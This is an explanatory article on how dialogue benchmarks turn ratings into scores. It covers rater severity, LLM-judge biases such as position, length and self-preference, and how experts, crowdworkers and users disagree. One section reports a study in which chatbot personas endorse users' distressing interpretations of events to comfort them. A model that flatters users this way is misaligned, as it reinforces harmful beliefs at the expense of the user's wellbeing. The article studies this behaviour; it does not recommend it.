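# Bias from expert annotators and LLM judges in dialogue benchmarks

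## How a conversation becomes a benchmark score

A dialogue benchmark is a fixed procedure for scoring AI systems on conversations of one or more turns. Conversations usually have no answer key, because quite different replies to the same message can all be good, so the benchmark needs a rater to judge each system's replies. The rater may be a human annotator, either a specialist trained in the subject, such as a physician, or a lay annotator, usually a paid crowdworker or an ordinary user. Since 2023, the rater has often been an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to rate the output of AI systems.

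Raters disagree both randomly and systematically. A physician may mark down a reply that a crowdworker likes, and an LLM judge may pick whichever response comes first in its prompt. A tendency that pushes scores in a consistent direction is a bias, and it carries over into any ranking based on those scores. Whether it changes which system ranks first depends partly on how the benchmark converts ratings into scores.

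### Three ways to score one reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and gets a sound answer. The user then mentions that last night's rice sat on the counter until morning, and asks whether it is still safe. System A says in two sentences to throw the rice out, because bacteria in it can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. System B gives a long, warm answer with some storage tips, but wrongly recommends heating the rice until it steams.

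In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees both replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, the rater scores each reply separately on a scale, so A might get 8 out of 10 and B 5. A rubric is a written list of criteria. Here the criteria might be that the reply tells the user to discard the rice, explains why reheating does not help, and covers storage. A meets two of these and B meets one. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge gives a yes or no on ten such criteria per question, and the total is the score. The researchers can also measure the judge's leniency, the average amount by which its total exceeds the correct one, but only because they built the answers themselves and know which criteria each one meets.

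Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that in pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth, but it may miss small differences, and its results are likely to change more when someone swaps the judge model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors put any question they like to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The team chose pairwise voting because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading standard.

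### From votes to a ranking

The simplest summary of pairwise votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. It depends on the system's opponents, so a mediocre system compared only with weak ones can have a higher win rate than a strong system compared with its equals. This matters for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately concentrated its votes on closely matched pairs.

Chiang and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives every system m a strength ξ and ties strength to votes by

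P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two systems' strengths, so the analyst can set one system's strength to zero. If A wins 75% of its votes against B, the gap between them is ln 3, or about 1.1. If B also wins 75% against C, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and the leaderboard sorts systems by strength. By January 2024, the platform had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users.

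A Bradley-Terry strength summarizes voters' choices. If most voters prefer System B's friendly but dangerous advice about rice, B gets the higher strength, just as it would if they preferred B because its advice was better.

### Severity, interaction and noise

To tell them apart one needs a model of the score itself. The simplest useful one is

score = system quality + rater severity + rater-by-system interaction + error.

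Quality is what the benchmark is meant to measure. Severity is a rater's habit of scoring everything lower or higher than other raters do, and in this sum it is negative for a harsh rater. The interaction is how much a particular rater raises or lowers a particular system's score beyond that habit. Error is noise that varies from one rating to the next and averages out to zero, so more ratings shrink it. Severity and interaction are biases, which more ratings from the same rater do not reduce.

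Let System A have a true quality of 7 and System B a true quality of 6, and leave error out.

| Rater | Severity | Interaction with A | Interaction with B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Severe | −2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Partial to B | 0 | −1 | +1 | 6 | 7 |

The severe rater scores both systems lower but keeps A ahead, while the partial rater puts B ahead. The partial rater's average score is 6.5, the same as the neutral rater's, so comparing the raters' averages would not reveal the partiality. Severity leaves the ranking unchanged only when the same raters score every system. If the severe rater scores only A and the neutral rater scores only B, A gets 5 and B gets 6, so B ranks first even though neither rater is partial.

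The same sum explains much of the appeal of pairwise comparison. A rater who compares A with B in effect subtracts one score from the other. This cancels the rater's severity, which appears in both scores, but not the interaction.

Votes on Chatbot Arena show that raters can become more severe without changing how they rank models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could pick a winner or make an absolute judgment that both answers were bad. The share of "both bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for a given pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among individual voters over time, so changes in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share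 of decisive votes showed no trend.

Exam boards have long had this problem with human graders, and the statistical methods for handling it come from exam grading. A many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a severity parameter. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries, the log-odds of a summary receiving one score rather than the score just below equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, the difficulty of the dimension being assessed, and a threshold for that step of the scale. The model has no interaction term, so it assumes that a rater is equally severe across all summaries and dimensions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that constant severity may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently from others.

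Generalizability theory, which also comes from educational testing, is used to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which includes only the components that reorder the responses, from absolute error, which also includes the components that shift every score together. Relative error matters when a benchmark publishes a ranking, and both kinds matter when it publishes a pass mark.

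Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, drew out what this means for a benchmark with a single judge. The measure is a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1: the variance that comes from real differences between systems, divided by that variance plus the relative error. Adding questions shrinks most of the error but never touches the system-by-judge interaction, so reliability can climb no higher than

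σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)).

Anand put that ceiling at 0.798 for a single current judge giving pointwise scores on questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark. This is just below the conventional threshold of 0.8, so adding questions would not be enough to reach it. In a smaller experiment with pairwise comparisons of 11 systems, the ceiling was 0.986, but that format is subject to position bias, where the order of the responses can change the verdict.

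High reliability in this sense does not rule out a bias that all the judges share, because the interaction term captures only their disagreements. If every judge on the panel overrates long answers, the systems that write long answers get extra points, and the formula counts those points as quality. Detecting a shared bias requires an outside standard, in practice usually human labels.

### Measuring agreement

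Researchers call the human label against which they check a judge the reference label. Four statistics do most of the work.

- Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label.
- Cohen's kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement to expect if both raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions.
- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, observed disagreement over the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales.
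- Kendall's tau compares two rankings: the number of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by all pairs (when there are no ties).

Measured agreement can depend heavily on the choice between comparing exact scores and comparing rankings. The severe rater in the table above has 0% agreement with the neutral one on exact scores, but their rankings are identical, with a tau of 1.

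Percent agreement can also make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters sort 100 replies into acceptable and unacceptable and agree on 80 of them. If each accepts half the replies, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6, which is respectable. If each accepts 90 instead and they still agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.1. Here both raters accept the same 80 replies, and each rejects 10 that the other accepts. If the benchmark is meant to find bad replies, 80% agreement is misleading because the raters never reject the same reply.

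### MT-Bench and the arrival of the LLM judge

LLM judges entered mainstream dialogue evaluation in the summer of 2023 with "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena". In it, Zheng and colleagues argued that existing tests, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, barely distinguished a chat assistant from the base model it was built from, although users strongly preferred the assistant. Human ratings captured the difference but were slow and expensive, so the paper proposed using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a substitute.

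MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In the pointwise version, GPT-4 scores each turn from 1 to 10, and a system's result is the average over all 160 turns. GPT-4 gave itself 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94 and the base model LLaMA-13B 2.61. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), from LMSYS, the organisation behind the Arena, added the score to the public leaderboard next to the rating from human votes.

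To check the judge, the team collected about 3,000 pairwise votes from 58 people on answers from six models. The paper calls them experts. They were mostly graduate students, more skilled than the average crowdworker but not specialists in the way that physicians rating medical advice are. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

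The 85% agreement figure made the method's reputation, but it excludes ties, which removed over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. A verdict also counted as a tie whenever GPT-4's choice changed after the answers were swapped, so the figure leaves out the cases where position bias decided the outcome. Guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Correcting for chance at those rates gives GPT-4 scores of roughly 0.70 and 0.49, respectively. Agreement also rose from 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, and a benchmark is most useful for comparing close models.

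GPT-4's higher agreement rate with people, 85% against 81% between people, doesn't mean that it was a better rater. If three voters choose A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, while a judge that says A agrees with two of the three voters. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues explain this in an appendix, where the majority vote agrees with individual voters 90% of the time.

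All of this describes models from the spring of 2023, which no one would now choose as judges. But *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, still uses the human figures of 63% and 81% as the reference point for its own judges, even though its task is quite different.

The 2023 paper also gave the first list of biases in chatbot judges. In the test for position bias, GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and the judges saw the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. The paper's remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times. The test for verbosity bias, now more often called length bias, used 23 answers containing a list, each padded with a reworded copy of its own list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded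 version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

The third item was self-enhancement bias, or self-preference, in which a judge rates its own model's output above what the quality warrants. In the additive model this is an interaction, so it can reverse a ranking. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The paper concluded that its data were not enough to determine whether the bias existed. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which the paper said could not easily be done.

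## What changes when different people rate the same conversations

GPT-4 agreed with human voters on MT-Bench 85% of the time, but those voters were mostly graduate students. A different annotator pool, meaning the group from which a benchmark recruits its annotators, might have voted differently. Researchers can test this directly by giving two pools the same conversations and comparing their ratings. It is fairly clear who the specialists are in medicine or therapy, but not in general-purpose dialogue, where researchers have used the word "expert" for engineering students, chatbot developers, their own co-authors and people with graduate degrees.

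### Callers, students and developers

An early comparison, *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013), analyzed 128 calls that 38 users made in a lab to Let's Go, Carnegie Mellon University's telephone system for Pittsburgh bus information. The users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 throughout each call, for a total of 2,897 exchanges. Advanced students of computer science and engineering, serving as "experts", then listened to the recordings and rated the same exchanges as if they were the callers.

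The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66. Cohen's kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.5. Ultes and colleagues concluded that expert ratings could generally replace user ratings, since they were similar enough and much easier to collect, as few people calling about a bus want to rate the system after every sentence.

The evidence does not fully support that recommendation. Every call started at a rating of 5 by rule, so about 4% of the pairs matched automatically. When Ultes and colleagues trained classifiers on the expert ratings and used them to predict the users' ratings, average accuracy across the five grades was 35% at best, compared with 50% for the best classifier trained on user ratings and 20% for guessing. The study also covered only one system, so it doesn't show whether users and experts would rank several systems in the same order.

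Seven years later, Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, found much less agreement. They took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university chatbots, with 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. One of the two, who had over three years of experience in dialogue research, then rated the same conversations. Kappa was 0.13 on the five ratings, and 0.22 after merging them into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5). The author rated 56 conversations low, compared with the users' 40, and gave only three conversations a 5, compared with the users' 20.

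The author was harsher than the users, but severity explains only part of the disagreement. If the author had only been stricter, they could have marked down the users' 40 low conversations plus 16 others, giving 84 agreements out of 100 and a kappa of about 0.69. The actual kappa of 0.22 corresponds to about 60 agreements, compared with 49 expected by chance. So the author and the users mostly disagreed about which conversations were bad. Because the only other rater was both a researcher and a reader of other people's conversations, this comparison cannot separate the effects of expertise, participation and personal taste.

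An earlier Alexa Prize result looks much more like one group simply rating more harshly. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that over a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as judges and talked to the same 15 chatbots as the public. Their average rating was 20% lower than the public's, but the two groups' rankings of the chatbots correlated at 0.93. However, each group held its own conversations, so the two could agree about the chatbots without agreeing about any particular conversation.

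Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, tried to untangle expertise from participation. They used 400 conversations with four chatbots and four groups of raters:

- 46 undergraduates who had held the conversations themselves
- 8 undergraduates from the same university who only read them
- 32 crowdworkers from the annotation company SurgeHQ, who also read them
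- 3 developers of a different chatbot, who read them too

The raters rated eight qualities, from grammar to overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5 and in pairwise comparisons. Agreement between groups on individual conversations was low. For the 1 to 5 ratings of overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 between the students who chatted and the crowdworkers. The highest value was 0.51, between the developers and the students who read the conversations.

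Finch and colleagues measured how far apart each group placed the chatbots using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two chatbots' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A group's overall severity cancels out of that difference. The developers consistently saw larger gaps between chatbots than the other groups did. On many qualities, the developers' values of d differed from another group's by more than 0.4, while on pointwise scores the other three groups rarely differed from one another by more than 0.2.

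Finch and colleagues suggest that the developers gave more extreme ratings where they disagreed with the others, and that expertise probably matters more than a rater's other characteristics. Ratings from three people on the same project, covering fewer than half of the conversations, are weak evidence for this. Three colleagues with similar tastes could produce the same pattern. The advice that follows is still sensible: a team that wants to know what ordinary users think of a chatbot shouldn't ask chatbot developers.

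### Taking part and reading

Both student groups came from the same university, so comparing them is that study's best test of whether people rate a conversation differently when they took part in it than when they only read it. The two groups agreed little on overall quality (alpha = 0.28). They may also have differed in motivation, because 46 students accepted the offer to chat with bots, while repeated attempts to recruit readers produced only eight.

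*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used far more readers. It covered 1,920 conversations in which people had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated it. New crowdworkers, recruited to the same requirements, read and rated these conversations, with three annotations for each task. Users' and readers' scores for the same conversation correlated at only 0.32.

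The correlation of 0.32 is low partly because the readers barely agreed with one another (alpha was 0.11 for the overall rating). The standard formula for averaging raters gives three such readers a combined reliability of about 0.27, so their average rating can't be expected to correlate with any other measure much above 0.52, the square root of 0.27. The readers may therefore have understood more of the users' experience than the 0.32 suggests.

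Averaging over many conversations removes most of that noise, and the system-level correlation rose to 0.97. But the rank correlation was only 0.61, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few systems. The readers reproduced the large gaps between systems but were less reliable at ordering close ones. They also missed that the users' ratings clearly depended on whether the situation was happy or sad.

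The chatbots in that study date from 2021 or earlier. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Three readers rated each of 96 conversations and were told to answer as if they were the user. The correlation between their average rating of how much they liked the conversation and the user's own rating was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for informational ones. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the readers' average was 3.67.

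In another of their examples, a user talking about taxes began rather formally, and the chatbot answered with phrases like "cutting it close, huh?" The user gradually became more casual. When asked how similar the chatbot's style was to the user's, the user gave it a 2 and the readers gave it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues think the user rated the similarity lower because they remembered having to adapt, while the readers noticed that the two styles ended up alike.

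A participant knows what they wanted from the conversation, what they already knew and how much effort it took to get an answer. An outside annotator has to guess all of this from the transcript. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), users agreed with a minority of the outside annotators rather than the majority in about a third of conversations. Adding annotators makes their average rating more stable but doesn't recover information missing from the transcript.

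How much is missing depends on the quality being rated. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. With about five readers per conversation, the reliability of the average score was 0.69 for the accuracy of the recommendations, but 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness. Finch and colleagues found that the two lay groups of readers matched each other most closely on whether a chatbot contradicted itself, and they suggest that distance from the conversation helps with such judgments.

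Users and readers sometimes give similar scores on average. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, people who rated their own recorded interactions and replacements who rated interactions they had not produced differed by only 0.009 points, after adjusting for things like translation quality. This rules out a large difference in how harshly the two groups rate, but it doesn't show that a user and a reader would agree on a particular interaction.

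### Experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref

The largest comparison of rater pools for general chatbot requests uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two "experts" compared each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. None of the raters took part in the conversations, so participation can't explain differences between the two groups.

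In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the winner in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. They then examined a sample of the disagreements by hand. Length contributed to 38% of them. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Format contributed to 20% of the disagreements, an ambiguous request to 20%, and errors in the responses to 14%.

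Zhang and colleagues treated the four annotators as one group. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, separated the experts from the crowdworkers. Each pool had only two people, so a disagreement left no majority, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. Jha therefore based the main analysis on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one pool called a tie. The human votes from MT-Bench gave similar results. The benchmark's authors and its recruited experts differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

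Jha attributes these reversals to the choice of pool, but ordinary disagreement between individuals could produce just as many. Suppose that all four annotators come from the same population, and that each independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time. Two of them will both pick it 64% of the time and both pick the other one 4% of the time. When each pair is unanimous, the two pairs will name opposite winners in

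2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² ≈ 11%

of cases. That is more than Jha observed, without any difference between the pools. A simple control would be to form two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and count the reversals between them. If mixed pairs reversed as often, having a graduate degree would not matter. Jha reports no such control, so the 9.2% is best read as the amount by which a benchmark's labels may change when it hires different people of any kind.

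Disagreement can also be much lower. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared crowdworkers' labels with their own on 200 pairs of chatbot replies. The two groups agreed on 86% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 6.5%. Each crowd label was a majority vote of five people, and the instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, both of which probably increased agreement.

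### Why the ranking did not move

Jha next ranked the six models twice, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical (Kendall's tau of 1), and the same happened on MT-Bench. Rankings can match even when raters disagree on individual conversations, because the disagreements can cancel out. If switching raters turns 50 of a model's wins into losses and 50 of its losses into wins, its win rate stays the same.

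The rankings used all 10,461 pairs, so Jha needed a rule for pairs on which a pool's two annotators disagreed. In the table below, "A, B, tie" means that the pool's label is whichever of the two annotators' labels comes first in that list.

| Rule when a pool is split | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, tie (Jha's rule) | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
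| Always call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |
| None (unanimous pools only) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 |

The share of opposite winners varies more than tenfold depending on the tie-breaking rule. One rule also moves four of the six models in the ranking, while the opposite rule leaves the ranking unchanged. Jha concludes that the first rule has this effect because the dataset is lopsided, with labels favouring the second response by 1.78 to 1. In a benchmark with two annotators per item, the tie-breaking rule can evidently matter more than who the annotators are.

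An unchanged ranking may mean that the choice of pool hardly affects win rates, or just that no two models were close enough to change places. To tell these apart, Jha measured how far the win rates moved. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours on the leaderboard swap when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. If the shifts are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is √2 times as large, or about 2.6 points before rounding errors. If they also follow a normal distribution, the probability of a swap across a gap of g points is

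p = 1 − Φ(g / 2.6),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A gap of 4.3 points gives a 5% chance of a swap, and a gap of 0.8 points gives 38%.

The best and worst of the six models were about 20 points apart. Six models spread evenly over that range would have five gaps of 4 points, and ten models would have nine gaps of about 2.2 points. If each neighbouring pair among K models swaps places independently with probability p, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1).

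| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap (Jha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

Jha trusts these figures because a bootstrap also gave 28% for six models. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a random sample of the real comparisons and rebuilds both rankings. But the table assumes evenly spaced models, while the bootstrap used the real gaps, which were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping on its own, so the same formula can't give only 28% for the whole leaderboard. With all five real gaps, the formula gives about 60%. The match at 28% therefore looks like a coincidence, and the 86% for ten models is an extrapolation from six observed shifts.

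It is still true that a smaller shift will reorder some models when a leaderboard has more of them in the same range. But the expected reordering is modest. With ten models, fewer than two of the nine neighbouring pairs would swap on average, and the models in those pairs would have nearly equal win rates.

Other ways of dividing raters may change rankings more. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Part of any such shift is noise, because each group casts fewer votes than the whole sample.

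### Which pool an LLM judge resembles

Reversals cancel out in a win rate, but not when researchers compare an LLM judge with human labels item by item. Jha ran three open-weight judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing every pair in both orders. The first three columns of figures cover only items where the judge's verdict was consistent across both orders.

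| Judge | Agrees with crowd | Agrees with experts | Difference | Difference on all items | Verdict reverses with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers. On the consistent items, all three 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Jha had committed in advance to a main analysis of all items, where the differences were smaller and two of the three intervals touched zero. Jha also discloses that a first run of the second judge, on half as many comparisons, failed the planned replication test, and that the effect appeared only with the larger sample. The lean towards the crowdworkers is probably real, since it has the same sign in every analysis,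 but its size is uncertain.

The cause of this lean is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the labels, which would make the lean larger for a judge with steadier verdicts. But on the consistent items, verdicts became steadier from the first judge to the third while the lean shrank from 6.9 to 3.7 points, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The evidence against it is not very strong, because the three confidence intervals overlap heavily and the trend disappears on the full set of items, where the middle judge has the largest lean. Jha also suggests that developers train such models on preferences collected from crowdworkers, and that the models' verdicts reflect those preferences as a result. Nobody has tested this for these three judges, and too little of their training data is public to check.

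The order of the responses and the output format affected the verdicts more, though neither had anything to do with the annotators. Changing the order reversed between 24% and 45% of verdicts. To test the format, Jha gave one judge the same 500 items with the same prompt and settings, and asked for the verdict either as a bare digit or inside JSON, a structured text format. The two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of items, with 146 verdicts moving from the first response to the second and three moving the other way. When Jha supplied the opening JSON text and read off the judge's most likely next token, agreement with the original JSON verdicts was 94.6%, so the surrounding text caused most of the change.

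### Which pool is right

Comparing two groups of raters, such as experts and crowdworkers, shows how much they disagree but not which group is right. Even when they agree, both may be mistaken. Many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, such as how long a response about necklaces should be, may have no right answer. In those cases, benchmark designers have to decide whose preferences the benchmark should represent.

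Users are the best raters when a benchmark is meant to measure satisfaction, since only they know whether they were satisfied. They are less reliable when it is meant to measure whether a system helped. In one experiment in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crosswords with the help of different language models and rated one of them, TextDavinci, as significantly more helpful than the rest. Yet it significantly improved the accuracy of their letters on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. The researchers suspect that people mistook its fluent, confident errors for help. They could compare the ratings with actual performance because crosswords have correct answers, which most conversations lack.

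## Specialist annotators compared with lay annotators

Replacing annotators who had graduate degrees with crowdworkers did not change the ranking of models on MultiPref. But judging emotional support, unlike judging replies to a typical chatbot request, often requires the skills of a physician or therapist. A reply can comfort someone while strengthening the belief that distresses them, and an untrained annotator may notice only the comfort.

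### Comfort and endorsement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three chatbot behaviours: Soothe (comforting the user), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgement of other people). For example, a user might write that their sister skipped their birthday because she has never cared about them. After acknowledging the hurt, a chatbot could ask whether something else kept the sister away, or it could endorse the user's view by agreeing that the sister is selfish. Each category covers three narrower behaviours, and raters mark whether each one is present and how strong it is.

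The team had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no persona, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. According to two LLM judges, both personas were more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

Ninety-four US adults each read one post with its three replies, so about three people rated each reply. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of the same replies. Both trained raters marked an Endorse behaviour as present in 30 instances, and the lay majority also marked it in 18 of these, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). The 30 instances may come from far fewer than 30 replies, because one reply can contain up to three Endorse behaviours. Where both trained raters marked an Endorse behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. For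 Soothe, the lay majority agreed with 86% of the instances that both trained raters marked as present, but only 59% of those they marked as absent.

The trained raters agreed well on Soothe (kappa = 0.80) and fairly well on Reframe (0.69), but less well on Endorse (0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64). The 60% therefore covers only the endorsements clear enough for both raters to mark, and excludes the many on which they differed.

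Much of the disagreement between lay and trained raters may come from noise rather than from lay people applying a different standard. Individual lay ratings of Endorse had a reliability of 0.08, which gives an average of three ratings a reliability of only about 0.2. Yet the average lay rating still agreed with the average trained rating at a kappa of 0.41. Lay raters seem to have picked up some of what the trained raters saw, so a larger lay panel might recover more of it.

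Lay raters also found the personas about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that helpfulness ratings hide a difference in behaviour. The averages do hide it, but raters may still have cared about endorsement. Across all replies, the friend endorsed the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Even if each endorsement raised a rating by a full point, the averages would differ by only 0.13, close to the 0.10 that the team estimated. Comparing the ratings of replies with and without endorsement would better test whether endorsement affected them.

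The study used only first replies, and the raters had not written the posts. In a longer conversation, a chatbot might comfort the user first and question their interpretation later. Endorsement can also be appropriate, for example when someone really has treated the user badly.

### Experts and crowdworkers on empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used whole conversations as well as single replies. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Raters answered three to nine questions about each conversation, depending on the dataset, with 21 different questions in all. The three experts, all co-authors of the paper, were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them.

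| Raters compared | Median weighted kappa over the 21 questions |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 |
| Median expert rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| Median expert rating and crowdworkers | 0.33 |

The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and they also interpreted some conversations differently. In one, the supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others thought it validated the speaker's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

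Experts agreed most on behaviors they could identify directly in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 on whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether the supporter explored the other person's experiences. It was 0.29 on whether a response communicated an understanding of those experiences, because raters have to judge what the supporter understood.

The LLM outperformed the crowd partly because its prompt contained the team's account of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. Most of the crowd ratings came from older datasets whose annotators had seen neither. The LLM also did poorly on one of the most important questions for safety, whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Its kappa with the experts on this question was 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts.

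In one dataset, the people seeking support had also rated the responses. On six of its nine questions, the crowdworkers agreed more closely with these ratings (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the crowdworkers' and the support-seekers' ratings. A rank correlation would show whether the experts were only stricter or disagreed with the support-seekers about which responses helped.

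### Whether experts share one standard

The experts in both studies had overlapping backgrounds but still disagreed on the less visible qualities. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied a more mixed group of three language-processing researchers and six people from the IT industry. The group rated business proposals rather than conversations, on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness.

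Lin and colleagues tried to get LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, to reproduce each expert's scores. Before any adaptation, it matched one expert exactly on 34% of scores and another on 2%. They then edited the model using each expert's professional background. Adding the expert's own written criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts. They think expert judgement is partly tacit, so the written criteria leave out much of what drives the scores. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, and may have been rationalizing. A small model may also make poor use of such descriptions.

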